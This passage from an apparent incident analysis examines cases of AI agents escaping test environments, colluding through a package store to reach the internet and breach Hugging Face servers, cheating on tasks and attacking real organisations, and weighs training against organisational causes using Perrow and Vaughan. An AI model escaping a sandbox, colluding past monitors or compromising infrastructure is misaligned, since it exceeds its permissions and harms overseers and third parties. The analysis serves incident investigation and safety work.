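The idea that AI agents might coordinate already existed. *AI Control* (2023), co-written by Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, considers copies of a model colluding to get past a monitor. The setting and motive were unfamiliar. The agents belonged to tests that should have had no contact with each other, and they were trying to satisfy a check that did not exist. A wider search might still turn up an earlier scenario with these details.

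GovAI also partly anticipated the contractor's role when it warned about customers who all depend on a few AI developers. But someone who read that warning wouldn't necessarily think to ask who had checked the network settings on a contractor's test machine.

Mylius's scenario is the most impressive match, because it includes a human decision as well as an escaping agent. In his version, the security team hesitates partly because it lacks the authority to overrule the research leaders. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who can pause or end an activity when a model misbehaves. A company that had read the scenario in 2025 could have made the same change a year earlier. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the on-call staff lacked authority on 27 June or simply saw no danger, so it is unclear whether the change would have helped.

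Such matches are easy to overrate after the event. Suppose people had published 200 scenarios, each with a 2% chance of resembling the year's most serious incident by luck. The chance of at least one match would be 98%, even if none of the writers had any insight. Vague scenarios also match more events. Anthropic's models did not escape from a test, because the connection was already open, yet the scenario "An AI agent escapes from a test" seems to fit that incident as well as OpenAI's. An engineer who prepared for an escape might have built a stronger barrier around the test without checking whether the existing one was switched on.

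A fairer comparison would count only the details that would have changed what somebody did. By that standard, RAND's game adds little here because it doesn't explain how the agents got loose. Mylius's delayed shutdown adds more because it focuses on one decision, which a company could rehearse with the people who would have to make it.

### Complex systems and gradual acceptance

Accident researchers offer two well-known explanations that do not start with a faulty part. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out one in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. Some are tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to step in. Perrow thought that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in a system with both features, however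 careful people are. He also warned that extra safety devices can create new interactions.

The Hugging Face attack fits part of this description very well. OpenAI had added the package store to limit contact with the internet, but the agents used it to contact each other and to reach the internet. The end of the attack was also fast. On 11 July, the agents took less than 12 hours to get from a first leak of internal information to running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

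But the weeks before the attack were not tightly coupled. OpenAI had 46 days to step in between its team's first observation in May and the breach, including 14 days after the June alarm. Anthropic's breaches don't fit Perrow's theory well either. An open connection that nobody checked is closer to what he called a component failure, and a simple check could have prevented it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she describes how engineers found damage to the seals of the booster rockets after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, the engineers came to expect damage they had once seen as a warning. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

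This seems to explain the slow part of the Hugging Face case. In May a team saw forbidden behaviour and nothing serious followed, and in June staff traced an alarm to similar behaviour and let the run continue. OpenAI also describes cheating on tasks as a long-standing problem in all current frontier models, and people may stop treating something that common as a warning. AISI may be an even better example, because it had accepted open internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough.

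The evidence for normalisation at OpenAI is circumstantial. Vaughan showed that the same people had seen the damage repeatedly and had written down why they accepted it, but OpenAI's report doesn't show that the responders in June knew about the observations in May. After the crash, the company also took the store offline on 5 July and reported the flaw to the manufacturer the next day, which does not suggest that staff had come to see such break-ins as normal. The evidence may better fit what Vaughan called "structural secrecy", where an organisation's divisions keep people from seeing the whole pattern even when nobody is hiding anything. OpenAI says the responsible leaders did not see the significance of the message board, which is consistent with this.

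Neither idea from Vaughan helps much with Anthropic's tests, where nobody had noticed a deviation and so nobody could have come to accept one. Structural secrecy might explain the government's unread inbox in the Medicare case, but ordinary slowness would explain it just as well. Both sociologists' theories are broad enough to fit many accidents in hindsight, so a partial fit with three cases supports them only modestly.

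### Is the model a better explanation?

The main alternative explanation is that training had given the models a tendency to pursue a task by whatever means worked. Good evidence supports this. Anthropic's three models responded differently to signs that they were attacking real systems, although their situations also differed. In AISI's July runs, five of the seven models took no action outside the test. OpenAI also traced some of the prototype's habits to rewards it had received in training.

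After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI had tested without these protections to find the limits of the models' abilities, which made isolating the test much more important.

In Anthropic's case, a model that stopped at the first sign of a real target would have done less damage, and closing the connection would have kept any model from reaching the three organisations. Both causes matter. A developer that can't yet train a model to stop reliably can at least check that the connection is closed.

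The two kinds of explanation differ most clearly in how well they explain delays. Training may explain why agents tried to leave a test or get around a refusal, but it cannot explain why a run continued after an alarm, why a connection stayed open for months or why a government waited weeks for an email. Organisational causes explain these delays better, although Perrow's and Vaughan's theories fit only some of them.

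Future investigations with a wider scope could settle more of this. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. The central questions would be what "motives" drove the model's behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. An accident investigator would also want to ask the people on call on 27 June what they knew about the events of May and what they thought would happen if they stopped the run.
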